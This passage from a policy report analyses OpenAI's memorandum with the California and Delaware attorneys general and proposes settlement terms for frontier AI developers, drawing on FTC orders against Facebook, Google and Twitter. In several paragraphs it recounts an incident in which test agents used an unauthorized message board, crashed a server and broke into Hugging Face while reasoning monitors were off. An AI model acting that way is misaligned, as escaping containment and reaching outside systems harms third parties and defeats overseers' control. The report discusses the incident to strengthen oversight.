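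| Subject | Commitment | Public record of the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them, as long as it holds Class N stock | In place |
| Separate directors | Within a year, one nonprofit-only director besides the safety committee's chair | Paul Christiano, announced September 9, 2026 |
| Directors' duty | On safety and security, OpenAI Group's charter tells directors to consider only the mission | Clause in place; its use unknown |
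| Safety committee | A contractual approval right over safety matters, and power to halt releases | Two formal requests for delay; contract unpublished |
| Resources | Company staff and technology, free, on the Foundation's reasonable request | No sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| Notice to the AG | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | No known event that required notice |
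| Meetings with the AG | Senior company staff quarterly, Foundation directors twice a year | Unpublished |
| Public report | Yearly, on progress toward the mission | None by September 2026 |

The rule on directors' duties is the most unusual. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its purpose against investors' financial interests, but OpenAI's directors may not consider those interests on safety questions. A director who voted to rush out a model purely to raise the share price would breach this rule. However, the Los Angeles Times notes that OpenAI has suggested broad release is one of the better ways to make AI safe, so a director could defend a fast release as serving the mission. Fortune reports that the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions", which leaves room to argue over when the rule applies.

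The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on OpenAI Group's board, though he can observe its meetings. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. SB 53 has no comparable provision. A company can satisfy that law's framework duty by following its own thresholds.

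Kolter is entitled to the information that OpenAI Group's board receives. If managers never tell that board about a leaking test environment, the memorandum gives him no separate right to be told. An AG could close that gap by requiring managers to report every loss of control directly to the committee.

### Charity law as leverage

Bonta used a California statute on the supervision of charities, which also covers out-of-state nonprofits that hold assets in California. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Neither AG relied on AI safety law, and SB 53 had not yet taken effect. Either AG could have sued to stop OpenAI's nonprofit from giving up control or assets on bad terms.

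A lawsuit could have cost OpenAI a great deal even if the company had won. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits by early 2026. OpenAI did not concede any wrongdoing, and in a May 2025 letter to Bonta's office it insisted that it was and would remain fully compliant with its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2025).

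States do not have the same leverage over Anthropic, Google or Meta, because none of them began as a charity. A judge hearing an unfair-competition case would also be unlikely to restructure a company's board, so an AG will usually have to negotiate board changes. California's November lawsuit gives it another chance to do that with OpenAI.

The memorandum is enforceable but sets no penalty for a breach. Both sides accepted the jurisdiction of San Francisco Superior Court over disputes, and neither can end the agreement alone. If Bonta sued over a breach, he would presumably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply, because the state would struggle to show it had lost money. If OpenAI disobeyed the order, it would risk being held in contempt.

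Bonta's strongest threat is to reopen the deal. He agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out nothing material, and he reserved all his rights. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, asked him to revisit the agreement because of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). But unwinding the restructuring after investors had relied on it would be very hard, and a judge would probably prefer a narrower remedy.

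Jennings has her own supervisory powers over the Foundation. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, quoted her saying her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The memorandum gives no one else an obvious right to sue, so enforcement depends on the two attorneys general.

The memorandum does not protect OpenAI from the lawsuit over Hugging Face, because its terms do not decide rights in other litigation. The promise of nonprofit control may even make it easier to hold the Foundation responsible, and both California and Florida have named it as a defendant. But any penalty the Foundation paid would come from charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect, so a settlement should make OpenAI Group pay.

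### The memorandum's first year

The safety committee has used its powers. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony partly answers Weissman, a critic who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee asked for the delays, so some may have come before the memorandum.

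The July incident was a harder test, and the committee's part in it is unknown. Not For Private Gain's account, based largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, shows that staff had several warnings:

- On May 12 agents began using an unauthorized internal message board.
- On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4 agents crashed an internal server.
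- On July 7, after patching the server, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.

OpenAI's monitors, which check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on those evaluations. Days later the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

The committee's power to halt releases would not have helped, because the models were still being tested. But its mandate also covers safety practices in model development, and it can require other safeguards. It could therefore probably have demanded a pause in testing if it had known. A settlement should expressly state the committee's power to pause testing and require managers to tell the committee before they resume tests after an escape.

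Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission, but the evidence for a breach is thin. The company's charter contains the clause that the memorandum describes. A careless decision by staff does not prove that directors put profit first, or even that they took part in it. OpenAI may therefore have kept its promise to the states without achieving the promise's purpose.

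The committee's lack of staff is a stronger criticism. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". The Foundation can ask for company staff free of charge, and its board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. It could therefore have staffed the committee without a new agreement.

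In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the federal government. Christiano was blunt about the danger of AI. The Foundation said he would join the safety committee and attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. It also credited the two attorneys general with strengthening its governance.

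Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The California Department of Justice's complaint against OpenAI attributes the same phrase to current and former employees. Christiano said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify. That is harder to do because the contract on the committee's approval right is unpublished.

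The *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026, apparently by EyesOnOpenAI, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not sit on the company's board. The report card calls Christiano's appointment last-minute, although he was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. It also claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to properly staff the safety committee, but the memorandum contains only a general promise of resources.

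The report card's criticism is stronger on conflicts of interest. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, held shares. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the board itself decides which relationships compromise a director's judgment. An AG negotiating again could write the test for independence into the agreement and count ties to large customers and suppliers as conflicts.

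The report card also accuses OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission statement and dissolving safety teams. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring, and the memorandum protects the version in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI can fairly reply that it has kept the structure the states asked for and added a critic of the industry to the committee. In response to California's suit, the company told the Associated Press that since July it had also created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions.

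### Facebook's privacy committee and its chief executive's signature

The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook went further in some respects. It required Facebook to create a board privacy committee with independent directors chosen by an independent nominating committee. Removing a member takes a supermajority vote, which protects members against Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes. The committee must approve the compliance officers who run the privacy programme, and only the committee can remove them. The outside assessor meets the committee and reports to the FTC.

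Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and once a year that the company complies with the order as a whole. A false certification can bring civil or criminal penalties. OpenAI's memorandum does not require Altman to certify anything.

The order seems to have made Facebook spend more on privacy, but it is less clear that it changed the company's decisions. Meta said in 2025 that it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme since 2019. Also in 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its product risk reviews, some of which the order requires. Attaullah Baig, a former WhatsApp security manager, sued Meta that year, alleging that it ignored security failures that violated the order and retaliated against him for reporting them. Meta disputes this.

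In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of violating the order, which Meta denied, but did not publicly accuse Zuckerberg of signing a false certification. An executive who signs a broad statement can usually say he relied on what his staff told him. A frontier developer's certification should therefore cover facts that someone has checked, such as whether every required isolation check took place and whether the incident log is complete. The officer in charge of containment should sign first, and the chief executive should confirm having read any exceptions.

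### Orders that follow a person

A certification duty normally applies to whoever holds the job, but an order can also bind an executive after they leave. The leading example is the FTC's case against Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company owned by Uber. In 2020, a hacker stole data on about 2.5 million customers, two years after an earlier incident exposed weaknesses in Drizly's security. The FTC alleged that the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had failed to put a senior executive in charge of security.

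The final order in 2023 bound Rellas personally for ten years. He must make sure that any other business collecting data on more than 25,000 people has a security programme if he runs it or is a senior officer responsible for its data security. Commissioner Christine Wilson objected to naming him, arguing that the FTC was second-guessing how a chief executive divides his attention among risks. The order continued to bind Rellas after Uber closed Drizly in 2024.

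This kind of order would suit frontier AI, where senior people often leave to run competing companies. A settlement could require an executive who oversaw unsafe tests to ensure that any frontier developer he later controls isolates its test environments. The order should bind only people with the authority to stop the tests, because punishing junior engineers would discourage them from reporting problems.

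Florida's claim against Altman rests on his own decisions. Its June 2026 complaint alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features went into production. Andhov's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* describes the allegation that he overruled safety staff even though OpenAI's documents had warned since at least 2023 that the model could coach people in committing crimes. This is potentially the most damaging claim against him. Florida courts generally require proof that an executive took part in the deceptive conduct, or controlled it with some knowledge of it, so a chief executive's title would not be enough.

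Florida seeks penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. OpenAI points to its protections for minors, including age prediction and parental controls. Altman lives in California, so he may also argue that a Florida court has no jurisdiction over him.

California's complaint names no executive, but its defendants include "Does 1-100", placeholders that would let Bonta add people later. California courts can hold executives liable under the UCL if they personally took part in an unfair practice or knowingly directed it. Bonta would need evidence of who approved resuming the evaluations on July 7, and he says OpenAI has given him few internal records.

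Naming an executive can also distort the negotiations, because the company may pay more or accept weaker safety terms to get that person dropped from the case. Facebook shareholders sued, claiming that the company's directors had overpaid the FTC in 2019 to protect Zuckerberg. He and other current and former directors settled the suit for $190 million in 2025. If OpenAI negotiates over Altman's liability, the Foundation's directors who don't sit on the company's board should decide what the company gives up to protect him.

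## Compliance reports and what happened when companies broke their settlements

After a company signs a settlement, most of what the state knows about compliance comes from the company itself. Many settlements have no assessor or monitor, so the AG depends on periodic reports, notices of incidents and the right to ask for documents. OpenAI is already under one such arrangement, in a matter that has little to do with AI safety.

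### OpenAI's reports on hiring

An employer that wants to sponsor a foreign worker for permanent residence must normally advertise the job to US workers first. The US Justice Department found reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI required applicants for such jobs to apply by mail while accepting online applications for other jobs. OpenAI denied this but settled in August 2026, agreeing to pay $1.2 million and set aside up to $2 million for back pay. Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 positions were at issue, so the deal could cost more than $320,000 per job.

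The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* lasts three years. Every six months, OpenAI must prepare a report listing these jobs, the number of applications for each, and how many applicants it considered qualified. The department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement* tells the public that OpenAI will face monitoring and reporting requirements. The agreement requires OpenAI to email its training attendance records to two named lawyers, but it only requires OpenAI to "prepare" the six-monthly reports and names no recipient for them. The department can get the reports under its general right to ask questions and require written answers, but it has to remember to ask for them.

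The agreement gives the federal government more control over how OpenAI advertises a small number of jobs than SB 53 gives California over how the company assesses catastrophic risk. OpenAI must submit its new recruitment policy for approval and, with a narrow exception for federal labor guidance, must wait for approval before changing it. Under SB 53, the company can rewrite its frontier AI framework without approval.

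### What a useful report contains

A compliance report is useful if someone can check it against other records. Meta must certify each year how many accounts of children under 13 it has acted against. The auditor must then confirm the number by examining how Meta recorded the removals and calculated the total, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*.

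A frontier developer could report the number of test sessions it ran, the isolation checks it did beforehand, and each time it lost control of an agent. It should have to write "none" when there is nothing to report, because the state can prove that a "none" is false, whereas an omission is easier to explain away. Yearly reports would be too slow for companies that release several models a year, and courts have accepted shorter intervals. In a 2019 UCL case about selling vaping products to minors, KandyPens agreed to an order requiring a compliance report every 90 days, according to a *Tentative Ruling* in the case.

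Ninety days is too long to wait for a report of a serious event. Facebook's 2019 FTC order requires it to document any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users and to send the FTC that documentation within 30 days of discovering the incident. A frontier AI settlement needs a shorter deadline and a trigger that engineers can recognize immediately, such as an agent reaching any outside system without permission. If the settlement borrowed SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI might not have to report another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

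The state also needs the company to keep the underlying records. In the hiring settlement, both sides agreed that further litigation was not reasonably foreseeable and lifted their legal holds, which are instructions to preserve documents for a lawsuit. That was a small risk in a case about a few job advertisements, but at an AI developer it could mean losing the agent logs that would show whether the company had kept its promises. ComplexDiscovery notes that even the Meta agreement contains no general command to keep compliance evidence, and that private plaintiffs may be able to demand whatever Meta does keep. Because this gives a company a reason to keep less, the settlement should set a minimum, such as keeping all agent logs until three years after the order ends.

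### Demanding documents and reading them

Most settlements leave the AG free to demand further documents, but companies don't always provide them. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that in October Arizona AG Kris Mayes asked a court to make the gaming platform Roblox answer her investigative demands about child safety, because its responses were incomplete. A stipulated judgment can shorten such a dispute by setting a deadline of, say, 14 days and sending any disagreement to the judge who already has the case. If the company misses the deadline, it has broken the order, and the AG doesn't need to start a separate proceeding.

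Compliance reports usually go to lawyers, often the ones who negotiated the deal. OpenAI's training records go to two trial attorneys whose names also appear on the agreement's signature page. These attorneys know the case well, but they take on new cases and eventually leave, while the company's duties may run for a decade. Multistate deals often have one office review the reports, as 40 states did with Nebraska in the Google location settlement. That saves work, but if Nebraska's lawyers miss something, the other states probably will too.

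The FTC has had the same problem on a larger scale. In 2019 its chairman told Congress that about 40 employees worked full time on privacy and data security, although the agency had orders against several of the world's largest companies. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security chief, told a Senate committee in 2022 that the FTC was overwhelmed and let companies assess their own compliance. He was in a dispute with Twitter, but the staffing figure supports his account.

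A lawyer reading a frontier developer's report would have particular trouble recognizing when a test was too weak to reveal anything. The settlement could make the company pay for a technical expert, whom the AG hires and directs, to review the reports. Several states could share the same expert.

### Time to cure

Many settlements require the government to warn the company and give it time to fix a violation before taking it to court. In the hiring case, the Justice Department must notify OpenAI of a violation instead of opening a new investigation or suing, and OpenAI then has 30 days to fix it to the department's satisfaction. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so OpenAI could violate it, fix the violation within 30 days and pay nothing.

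A cure period is sensible for a missing job posting, which the company can still post. A frontier AI settlement should allow one for late reports and incomplete paperwork, but not for false statements, tests run without the required isolation checks, or a second breach of the same term. Without the exception for second breaches, a careless company could use the cure period again and again.

### How three breaches came to light

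Google, Facebook and Twitter each paid a large penalty for breaking an FTC privacy order.

| | Google | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order took effect | October 2011 | August 2012 | March 2011 |
| Who exposed the breach | A Stanford researcher and the Wall Street Journal | Journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee | Twitter |
| Time from order to exposure | 4 months | 5½ years | 8½ years |
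| Time from exposure to penalty | 6 months | 16 months | 31 months |
| Penalty | $22.5 million (2012) | $5 billion (2019) | $150 million (2022) |
| Penalty in company revenue | About five hours | About a month | About 11 days |

Google's order resulted from the launch of Buzz, a social network, which Fox Business' *Google to Pay $22.5M in Settlement Over Privacy Charges* calls botched. Google then tracked users of Apple's Safari browser with cookies, small files that identify a browser, after telling them it would not. TechRadar's *Google to fork over record $22.5 million in FTC Safari cookie case* dates the conduct to several months in 2011 and 2012. Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, found the code responsible. Inside Privacy's *FTC Approves $22.5 Million Consent Decree to Settle Charges* says public scrutiny began with a Wall Street Journal article in February 2012.

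The FTC announced the penalty that August and also required Google to disable the cookies. Its chairman, Jon Leibowitz, warned that companies that broke FTC orders would pay many times what compliance would have cost. That may have been true of Google, since respecting a browser's settings costs little, but 9to5Mac estimated that the fine equaled about five hours of Google's revenue. A federal judge approved the penalty on November 16, 2012, according to a later FTC statement.

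Facebook's breach took far longer to surface. The Guardian reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had used data from Facebook. The FTC did not announce an investigation until March 2018, after Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, had given journalists a much fuller account. PwC's clean reports in the meantime had given the agency no reason to look. The FTC alleged that Facebook had let apps collect data about their users' friends, many of whom didn't know and so never opted out. It also alleged that Facebook had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules.

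According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Business Takeaways from the FTC $5 Billion Settlement with Facebook* (2019), five of the six counts alleged violations of the 2012 order, and Facebook reported strong quarterly earnings on the day of the announcement. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented because he thought the settlement did little about the company's unjust gains. He had a point, since the FTC never published an estimate of what Facebook had earned from the violations. Still, a penalty of a month's revenue is far larger than one of five hours' revenue, and the settlement also required the board committee and certifications that Facebook had until then avoided.

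The sixth count concerned phone numbers. The FTC said Facebook had asked users for their numbers to secure their accounts without telling them that it also used the numbers for advertising. Less than three months later, in October 2019, Twitter disclosed that it had done much the same. The FTC later alleged that Twitter's practice lasted from May 2013 to September 2019 and affected more than 140 million users. Twitter may have checked its own systems because of the Facebook case. If so, Facebook's penalty brought to light a violation that Twitter's own compliance work had not uncovered in six years.

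Routine reports do not seem to have revealed any of these three breaches, though these are the best-known cases, and the FTC may have caught smaller breaches through such reports and settled them quietly. Mayer could find Google's because the code ran in any Safari user's browser, but outsiders can't examine a developer's test environment that way. They learned of the July attack because its victim, Hugging Face, noticed it and spoke up. If an agent escaped and did no visible damage, outsiders would probably learn of it only if an employee reported it or the company admitted it.

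A settlement should therefore reward companies for reporting their own breaches. It could halve the penalty for any breach that the company reports within a week of finding it, unless the AG hears of the breach from someone else first. The discount should be in writing, because Twitter reported its own conduct and still paid a much larger share of its revenue than Google, which a researcher had caught.

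### What a breach would cost in California

If Bonta wins or negotiates an injunction against OpenAI under the UCL, section 17207 of the Business and Professions Code will cap the penalty for breaking it at $6,000 a day for each violation, or about $2.2 million for a breach that lasts a year. Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) and a May 2026 copy, Counsel Stack's *California § 17207*, give the same daily figure. The penalty for a year-long breach would be about 0.4 percent of annual revenue for a company just over SB 53's revenue threshold. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI's finance chief said that its annualized revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, which would make the same penalty equal to about an hour of its revenue.

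The state could raise the total somewhat by adding a claim under California's separate false-advertising law, which Bonta's suit does not appear to include. Breaking an injunction under that law carries the same $6,000 maximum, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17535.5*. If both OpenAI entities broke both injunctions every day for a year, the maximum would be about $8.8 million, or roughly four hours' revenue. Section 17207 requires the judge to consider the defendant's net worth, but the penalty can't exceed the cap.

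The section also covers only intentional violations, so a company that carelessly skipped its isolation checks might owe nothing. To collect, the state has to file a new civil action, although that action goes ahead of most other civil cases on the court's calendar.

California district attorneys and city attorneys can also sue for the penalty for violating an injunction, even if a court in another county issued it. If a future AG lost interest in a judgment against OpenAI, the Los Angeles city attorney could still sue. Local officials have no such power under the states' judgment against Meta.

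A settlement can make up for the low maximum penalty by defining what counts as a violation. If each test session started without an isolation check were a separate violation, a company that skipped the check for 1,000 sessions could owe $6 million, and one that skipped it for 100,000 could owe $600 million. OpenAI would object that a single software fault could produce that many violations overnight. A cap linked to revenue, perhaps 2 percent a year, would address that concern and still allow a penalty large enough for a board to notice.

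The parties can also agree in advance on a fixed sum for violations. In October 2026 New York and Connecticut settled with a pediatric health network and its IT contractor over a data breach. Crowell & Moring reports that the two companies must pay about $2.6 million, and another $1.3 million, half the original amount, if either violates the agreement.

A California court might not enforce this arrangement, depending on how it is structured. In *Greentree Financial Group v. Execute Sports* (2008), a California appeals court refused to enforce a stipulated judgment for far more than the defendant had agreed to pay in the settlement, because the extra amount punished a missed payment and bore no reasonable relation to the harm the missed payment caused. A state collecting civil penalties has a better argument than the private creditor in that case, but it would be safer for an AG to set a large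 civil penalty for the original conduct and suspend most of it as long as the company complies.

Contempt can cost a company more than any of these sums. In 2015 the identity-protection company LifeLock agreed to pay $100 million, about a fifth of its 2014 revenue, to settle the FTC's contempt charges. Apple's recent case is closer to California's suit because it began with a UCL injunction, though that injunction followed a trial. In 2021 Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who later approved the Meta judgment, ordered Apple to let app makers direct customers to other ways of paying. In 2024 Apple allowed this but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on those purchases. In April 2025 she held the company in contempt, barred the commission and referred the matter to federal prosecutors. An appeals court later upheld the contempt finding but thought the complete ban on commissions went too far.

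Apple's opponent, Epic Games, understood the business, objected within weeks and had money to litigate. A state enforcing testing duties would have no such ally unless it appointed one, which is another reason to have a monitor who can bring evidence to the AG.

Federal judges have the contempt powers that LifeLock and Apple faced. In a California state court, where Bonta sued OpenAI, contempt fines are small, so the settlement itself has to include penalties that deter violations. Restrictions may work better than fines, because a company racing to release its next model would probably fear a suspended training run more than a $6,000 fine. If the developer misses a required isolation check, the order could automatically suspend that test environment until the company proves that it is sealed. The order could also last an extra day for each day of violation.

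### States enforcing their own settlements

States have occasionally taken companies to court for breaking settlements with them. The 1998 tobacco settlement, which a court in each state had entered as a judgment, banned companies from targeting young people in their advertising. In 2001 California sued the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds over its magazine advertisements. The next year a judge in San Diego found that the advertisements had reached teenagers about as often as young adult smokers, and fined the company $20 million. An appeals court upheld the finding of a violation in 2004 but told the judge to reconsider the amount, and the parties settled for $17.25 million.

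Anyone could read the advertisements, and research firms measured how many teenagers saw each magazine, so the state could prove its case without relying on the company. The tobacco settlement also gave the states $50 million for enforcement, which paid for staff to look for violations.

Purdue Pharma's alleged breaches were much harder to see, because much of its marketing consisted of private visits to doctors. In 2007 it paid $19.5 million to 26 states and the District of Columbia over its marketing of the opioid OxyContin, and agreed to judgments that required truthful marketing and a program for spotting suspicious prescribing. In 2018 Tennessee sued Purdue, partly for breaking its judgment. Arizona, whose consumer law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation of an injunction, went back to the court that had entered its judgment. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019,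 by which time the opioid epidemic had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. The filing halted the states' cases before any court had decided whether Purdue had broken the 2007 judgments.

Cases against companies for breaking their settlements seem to be rare, though some violations may be resolved privately. An AG who sends a warning letter and gets a correction has no reason to publish it, and cure periods encourage AGs to handle violations this way. The small penalties probably also discourage states from suing to enforce a settlement. An AG who learns of new misconduct can often do better with a new lawsuit, which allows new penalties and isn't limited to the terms of the old deal.

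In 2018 Facebook paid Washington State $238,000 to settle claims that it had failed to keep required records of political advertisements. The state sued again in 2020 over the same kind of failure, and in 2022 a judge imposed a $24.7 million penalty under the campaign-finance law, about 100 times the original payment. In a frontier AI case, an AG could bring a second suit seeking SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation if the company had also broken that law. But breaking a duty that exists only in the settlement, such as a named outside test, would give the AG no new statutory claim.

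New suits can be slow as well. The states settled their Cambridge Analytica claims against Meta for $459 million only in August 2026, seven years after the FTC penalized the company for much the same conduct.

The shortage of people to read compliance reports probably matters most. An AG can do little about a breach that nobody in the office notices, and the tobacco case came out of one of the few settlements that paid for enforcement. A frontier AI settlement could set aside a few million dollars a year for the AG's own engineers. The cost would be small for OpenAI, but the company would have to expect someone to read its reports.

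## How long settlements last and how they are changed

A state can enforce a promise only while the settlement containing it is in force. Settlements last anywhere from about three years to forever. Officials mostly chose those periods for companies whose products change slowly, whereas frontier developers replace their products within months.

### Typical terms

| Arrangement | Usual length | What can alter it |
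|---|---|---|
| Order issued by the FTC itself | 20 years | A government lawsuit over a breach normally restarts the 20 years |
| FTC order entered by a federal court | No end date | A judge has to end it |
| Meta's 2026 judgment with the states | Ten years for most duties, five for teenagers' time limits | The time limits last ten years if Snap, TikTok and YouTube become bound by similar ones |
| Corporate monitor | About three years | The government can usually extend it or end it early |

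The FTC adopted the 20-year term in 1995. Before that, its orders never expired. Kelley Drye's *Rethinking FTC Order Duration* argues for a ten-year default, with separate end dates for individual provisions. It notes that the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau usually impose shorter orders and warns that long ones lock companies into outdated ways of complying. The warning fits AI well, because Twitter's first FTC order took effect more than 11 years before ChatGPT appeared, when nobody could have written a useful duty about AI agents.

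Short orders are worse because breaches take years to surface. A three-year order would have ended long before Facebook's or Twitter's breach came to light. A three-year monitorship that began when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would have ended four months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the monitor would have spent most of its term studying chatbots and left just as agents became dangerous. A frontier AI settlement should therefore last for years but be easy to update.

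A long settlement also needs outside checks for its whole length, and Meta's judgment does not provide them. PPC Land reports that the auditor's role ends 120 days after the fifth annual report, probably in mid-2032, about four years before most of the duties expire in August 2036.

### Changes that both sides agree on

The easiest way to change a judgment is for both sides to sign a revised version and ask the judge to approve it. Judges seldom refuse, because neither side opposes the change.

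The parties can also agree on changes in advance. Under the parity clause in Meta's settlement, if another state wins a stricter daily limit, night block or school-hours limit within 24 months, the participating states get it within 30 days, and nobody has to prove that circumstances have changed. A frontier AI settlement could do the same for tests, for instance by automatically adopting any stricter containment check that the developer accepts in another state.

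The parties can also agree to end an order early. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department asked a court to cancel TikTok's 2019 decree on children's privacy after a $400 million payment. A developer might make a similar offer to an AG whose state needs money, or wait for a successor who dislikes the settlement. The judgment could make this harder by requiring the AG to publish any proposal to loosen it, with reasons, 30 days before asking the judge to approve the change.

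### When only one side wants a change

If the other side refuses, the party seeking the change must file a motion. In federal court, Rule 60(b)(5) lets a judge relieve a party from a judgment when "applying it prospectively is no longer equitable". The Supreme Court explained how this standard applies to agreed orders in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Boston officials had agreed to build a jail with one inmate per cell, but the number of inmates outgrew the plan and the sheriff asked to put two in some cells.

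The Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) sets out the test for changing a consent order. The party seeking the change must show a significant change in the facts or the law. If it relies on a change in the facts, it must also show that the change makes compliance more onerous, unworkable or harmful to the public. The judge then asks whether the proposed new terms are suitably tailored to the problem.

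*Rufo* also puts a heavy burden on a party that seeks to modify a settlement because of a change it expected when it signed. A developer can hardly tell a judge in 2028 that it never expected its models to outgrow a test it accepted in 2027, and a state that wants a harder test would have much the same problem. Neither side should count on replacing an outdated test by motion, so the settlement needs its own procedure for updating it.

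California's rule is looser. Section 3424 of the Civil Code and section 533 of the Code of Civil Procedure let a judge modify or dissolve an injunction if the facts have materially changed, if the law has changed, or if doing so would serve "the ends of justice". Bonta sued OpenAI in state court, so this rule would govern a judgment there. The broad third ground would help a state that wanted stricter terms after a new kind of incident and, equally, a company that wanted its obligations reduced or ended.

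### X Corp. and the assessor who resigned

Twitter's 2022 settlement over its misuse of users' phone numbers and email addresses consisted of a federal court order and a new FTC order. The court order imposed the penalty and required Twitter to consent to the FTC order, which contained nearly all the continuing duties, including a privacy and security program and regular outside assessments. Elon Musk bought the company that October and later merged it into X Corp. In July 2023, X asked the court to end or modify the settlement and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath.

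X argued that the FTC was using the order to harass it. The agency had sent three demand letters in the five months before Musk took over. Afterwards it sent 17, containing more than 200 demands. The government replied that the agency had good reason to ask more questions because Musk had ordered at least five rounds of job cuts, which had reached security and compliance staff.

Both sides relied on the testimony of David Roque, a partner at Ernst & Young (EY), which Twitter had hired as its assessor. Roque said FTC staff had suggested they expected EY to find deficiencies and, before EY began its work, had given it a list of procedures to carry out. He found this unusual and feared that the agency was trying to influence the result. But he also explained why EY resigned. X had told EY in December 2022 that it lacked the staff to support an assessment, and in February it proposed starting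 in mid-March, which EY thought left too little time. Many of the people responsible for particular privacy controls had left, and EY doubted that X still had an executive who could vouch for the program.

Both complaints seem fair. An agency that tells an assessor what to find gives the company a reason to attack the report later. An AG can avoid this by putting every procedure it wants into a written work plan that the company also sees.

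Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson denied X's motion on November 16, 2023, without deciding who was right about EY or applying the *Rufo* test. X wanted relief from duties in the FTC's order, but Rule 60(b) lets a judge change only the court's own orders. He reasoned that X would still have to obey the FTC's order even if he cancelled the whole court order.

In its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026), filed in May, X Corp. then asked the FTC to set the order aside or end it by December. X says that compliance has cost almost $17 million, that everyone responsible for the original failures has left, and that the order slows American AI by diverting engineers to paperwork. Its new assessor, FTI Consulting, has completed two reviews, and X says the latest found no material noncompliance.

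The clean review is X's best argument, though Facebook's history shows that such a review can miss a lot. The argument about departed staff is weak because their departure was one reason EY could not do its job. A frontier developer would be tempted to make the same argument after a merger or a change of chief executive, so a settlement should specify that new management alone is not grounds for ending it.

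The FTC (2026) invited comments until July 2 and said it would then vote, but it does not appear to have announced a decision by mid-November. Privacy groups opposed the petition, while 12 states led by Iowa supported it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Iowa also leads the 15 states seeking records from OpenAI. A company under a long order can reasonably hope that some of the governments enforcing it will eventually lose interest, though Iowa's position on X doesn't mean that it would be lenient with OpenAI.

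### Extending Microsoft's judgment

States have persuaded a judge to extend a judgment over a company's objection. Microsoft's antitrust judgment was due to expire in November 2007, but the company was still fixing the technical documents that the licensing terms required. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to extend those terms by two years. California and other states asked for the rest of the judgment to continue until 2012, and the Justice Department did not join their request.

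In January 2008 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended the expiring terms to November 2009. She reasoned that the parties had meant the terms to work together and that the delay had prevented this. She stressed that the extension was not a punishment. Microsoft later agreed to a further 18 months.

The judgment had an extension clause, but it applied only if the court found a pattern of wilful and systematic violations. Lateness alone did not meet that standard, so the states had to rely on the general power to modify the judgment. An AG settling with a frontier developer should tie extensions to results instead. If the developer takes a year to build the isolated test environment it promised, the order should automatically last a year longer.

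### The FTC's attempt to tighten Facebook's order

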